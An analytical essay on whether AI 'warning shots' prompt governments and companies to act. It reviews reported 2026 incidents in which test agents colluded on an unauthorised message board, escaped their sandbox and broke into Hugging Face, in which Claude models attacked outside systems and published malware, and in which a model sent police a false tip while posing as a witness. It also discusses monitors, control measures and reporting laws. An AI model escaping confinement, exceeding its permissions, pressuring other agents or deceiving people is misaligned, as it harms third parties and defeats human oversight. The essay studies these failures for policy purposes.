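*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses the response to Covid as a guide to how governments might respond to an AI disaster. The pandemic killed millions of people. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but either way the pandemic showed what an escaped virus could do. Even so, governments went on allowing gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Banning it should have been fairly easy, since few people do it, taxpayers fund much of it and hardly anyone makes money from it. Because governments failed to ban it after such a large disaster, Soares saw little reason to expect them to restrain the rich AI industry after a smaller one.

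He considered two replies. AI may need a different kind of government action, which would make the comparison unfair, or governments may respond well when sensible advisers are senior enough. He had some sympathy for the second, but wanted its supporters to test it on an easier problem first.

Covid only partly supports his view. People were getting vaccines less than a year after the first reports of the disease, partly because governments had ordered them in advance. But President Trump didn't order a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until May 2025, more than five years after those reports. Governments responded quickly to a disease that was already filling hospitals, but they were slow to take the kind of action a warning shot calls for, which is guarding against a possible future disease.

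Stefan Schubert's essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* had already argued that forecasters often make the opposite mistake and underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Schubert's most useful example is the millennium bug. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Americans alone spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and very little broke. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so the danger was probably smaller than predicted.

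Schubert separates a warning, which says what will happen if nobody acts, from a prediction, which takes people's reactions into account. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if nobody acts and *a* the chance that somebody acts and prevents it. Then

chance of disaster = p × (1 − a).

If *p* is 50% and *a* is 80%, the chance is 10%. A forecaster who announces 50% gives a fair warning but a bad prediction. Schubert offers this as one reason to be less pessimistic, but doesn't claim that people never sleepwalk into anything.

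He and Soares disagree about how large *a* is, and it varies between dangers. The millennium bug was practically a ticking-clock plot. Everyone knew the date, programmers knew how to fix the problem, and a company that ignored it would have hurt mainly itself. With AI, nobody knows the date, there is no agreed fix, and a company that slows down alone bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit. The millennium bug is therefore weak evidence of what people will do without a known deadline.

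People also have to interpret a warning shot. After an accident that does little harm, some conclude that something worse is coming. Others conclude that the fault was minor, or that AI is evidently powerful and their country needs more of it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that most of the work of interpreting a warning shot happens beforehand. Its author had spent years thinking about what various AI abilities would mean for safety, so seeing a computer talk was enough of a warning. On this account, earlier warning shots failed because even the experts disagreed about what they were seeing. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that almost nobody was working on what to do after one.

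### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves, were supposed to be solving hacking exercises in a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those may have no solution. Agents that got stuck found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then looked for help on other people's computers.

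Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which did not improve their test scores. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. They had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but wrongly expected a checker to reject answers they had got by cheating.

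The incident included a countdown set by an AI. When one agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The first agent then carried on. Nobody at OpenAI was following the countdown because, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses, the company didn't know that the attack was happening.

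OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several hints the company had been given. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking exercises and the message board, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the evening of 8 July.

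They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, starting on a Saturday, and the company detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and said the company had told law enforcement but didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. One reader commented that this was "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another corrected it to *Terminator 3*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about its own systems. It connected the two cases on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

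The leaders who could have stopped OpenAI's tests recognised the danger eight or nine days after the break-in, so the window for intervention, as defined, was negative. The late-May sighting came about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Either warning was early enough, since OpenAI needed only about a day to shut the exercises down once its leaders understood what was going on, but the May warning never reached them in a form they understood.

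OpenAI acknowledges, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signs should have led to a faster response. The qualification is fair, because people who test thousands of agents presumably see many odd things that turn out not to matter, and a company that stopped for each one would get little done.

OpenAI now expects the people on duty to pause the activity when the most severe kind of alert comes in, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule they would have had to pause the test, provided the system had given the alert that rating. The rule saves time that people would otherwise spend arguing, but it depends on an alert going off. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, though the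 company had studied this incident before it ran the check.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Outsiders have only a partial view of it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, which chose which dates and questions they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't question the model behind most of the attack. They also admitted considering the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version on the discussion site LessWrong, praised the work but objected to the terms of the investigation. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

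Even people who follow AI closely discounted early reports. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls assuming that a story about agents leaving each other notes was probably garbled.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, started telling the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by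 then had not noticed the break-ins.

In one incident, the model put malicious software on a public site that programmers install code from. The site's automated security system removed it after about an hour, before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. By then, 15 computers had run the software.

While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in files that its first search had missed. It also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. On 9 September, it reported that the models had misread or ignored strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer evidence, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly behaved as before and stopped only when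 the evidence was unmistakable.

For six weeks, Anthropic therefore knew that something had gone wrong but partly misunderstood what it was. It said one reason for the mistake was that it had made its first disclosure quickly. Companies that report quickly will sometimes report the wrong cause, and people who design a response in the first month may be fixing the wrong problem.

The fourth set of disclosures came on 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. One incident involved a website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder.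 It posed as somebody who knew about the case, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", and officials met the company's representatives.

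| Incident | When it happened | When the company understood | Public disclosure | First outside response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| Three Anthropic test incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | In one incident, the code site's security system, after about an hour |
| Fourth Anthropic test incident | January | August | 9 September | METR, which had agreed to investigate by 9 September |
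| False tip to police | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police, by 10 October |

In every row except possibly the false tip, the company took longer to notice the incident than to make it public. Hugging Face had the shortest delay, about a week between the attack and OpenAI's alert. The January incident stayed hidden for about seven months.

One disclosure did lead to others, however. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found the January case because it was preparing material for outsiders. But Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and 2 September, saw nothing in the same dates to suggest that the company would ever have caught the incidents on its own.

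### What people did next

The companies reacted within days. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of models behind most of the attack, except for one version that it found on 29 July. It also paused a stage of training on its newest models, and at the end of August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Some of these changes were expensive, but all were voluntary and the companies can reverse them.

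On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training.

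None of this obliges anyone to act, except for Anthropic's self-imposed promise to admit evaluators. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would write rules to suit itself. Critics on the other side have had the same worry. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden state laws.

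California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A court can order a company to pay or to change what it does, but this one has not yet done either.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals put forward in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.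 If it had become law on 4 December, they would start in June 2028, around the time by which Kokotajlo, in early 2026, expected AI to program on its own.

It is hard to tell how much of this the incidents caused. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that the industry and the Trump administration had been arguing about the latest models for weeks before either company's incidents came to light. A letter with over 1,100 signatures may well have been in preparation before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to both the incident and the abilities of its next model, Astra. The link is clearest where people say what they are responding to, as in Anthropic's review, Casar's letters and California's lawsuit. Judging the effect on the bills would require knowing what Congress would have done if the incidents had not happened.

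So far the evidence fits Schubert's view better for the companies and Soares's view better for Congress, though five months is a short time for a legislature. Even with the ozone hole, which counts as a success, governments took two years after the discovery to agree on binding cuts, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI leaves people that much time.

The companies stopped particular tests, models and training runs, but they kept building stronger systems. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world. This roughly fits the pattern of fixing the fault and carrying on, though the break was longer than usual. Whether it is reckless depends on how good the repairs are.

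### Thresholds that somebody sets in advance

If people respond too slowly after a warning, they can try to make some of the decisions beforehand. Several AI companies have rules that require specific responses if tests show that a model has certain capabilities. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its security before using a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The company usually runs the tests and carries out the response itself.

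For such a rule to help, the threshold has to lie well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose ability rises by *v* points a month, the response takes *r* months, the company tests every *s* months and the test can be wrong by *e* points. The gap must be at least

v × (r + s) + e.

If test scores rise one point a month, a response takes six months, tests run every three months and scores can be off by three points, the threshold must be 12 points below the danger level. If progress doubles in speed, the threshold must be 21 points below. A company that leaves its threshold unchanged while progress speeds up loses its margin. The calculation also assumes that someone knows where the danger level is.

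Anthropic's latest self-assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may be an improvement, since early thresholds were often vague, but a company that can change a threshold as its models approach it has made a weaker promise than it seems. The report also acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

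*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, identified two further problems. Models scored so high on Anthropic's best tests of research ability that the tests no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic had also gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

METR then checked the report's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's main judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect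 a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

Why the reviewers agreed matters more than the fact that they did. If a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm, that reassurance no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic releases several models a year. People relying on the reassurance would need a good measurement of when it stops holding, and the reviewers doubted they would get one.

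Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains part of the difficulty in judging this. Much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

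A threshold is supposed to prevent the kind of dispute that follows an ambiguous accident. But in this case, well-informed people with unusual access could say only that a model had plausibly crossed one some months earlier. I still think measurements are useful, because METR's reviews gave outsiders a better idea of the uncertainty than the company's rating of "low" did.

However, METR can't make a company act on what it finds. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The later reviews were more critical than this argument would suggest, but they left the decision with Anthropic.

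### Legal deadlines for reporting

Some laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law with a limit of 72 hours.

A reporting deadline starts running only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover its April case and six days to publish it, so a deadline could have shortened only the six days. The January case went undiscovered for seven months, and a deadline would have had no effect during that time. A company that checks fewer records discovers fewer incidents and has less to report. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a case, and its later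 search covered 481 million. To produce earlier warnings, a law would have to specify how thoroughly companies must search.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

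The definition of an incident can also exclude some warnings. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that reveal a much greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody may fit neither category. This is a problem because warnings are most useful before anyone is hurt.

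Even a prompt report doesn't ensure action. The emergency office can read it and pass on what it learns, but the law doesn't let the office halt a company's training. A legal duty to report does have one clear advantage over relying on goodwill, because it makes staying silent risky too. OpenAI published a detailed account in August and California sued it in November, so another company's lawyers might well advise saying less next time if the choice is theirs.

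### Sixty to ninety days

Amodei's November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait is meant to give people time to intervene when progress might otherwise speed up most. It would begin whenever a company had a much stronger model, so nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous.

That makes the trigger simpler than a danger threshold, but somebody still has to define "much stronger". If the rule applied to a jump of ten points on some scale, a company could make three jumps of four points and never wait. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had gone through a wait. They would also need the power to enforce the rule, which a voluntary promise wouldn't give them. The bills in Congress might, but an American law would not bind a developer in China.

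The incidents of 2026 give some idea of what people can find out in that time. OpenAI took about eight weeks from first seeing the message board to having an investigation that its leaders understood, just within 60 days. The false tip took up to 81 days to surface, and the April incidents took about three months. The January incident would have lasted longer than either waiting period. Staff who knew they had a fixed period to search would probably have found things faster, as Anthropic did once it started looking.

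Outside reviewers would have to be faster as well. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. A 90-day wait starting that day would have ended on 13 October, a week before METR published its first review and more than three weeks before the second. Evaluators already working inside the company could start sooner, which may be why Amodei proposes both measures together.

A wait also helps only if people act on bad findings. If they discovered a fault on day 80 and needed four months to repair it, they would need the power to extend the wait, and the company's competitors would be gaining on it throughout.

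Testing would continue during the wait to find faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while taking a test, and a model that OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the attack.
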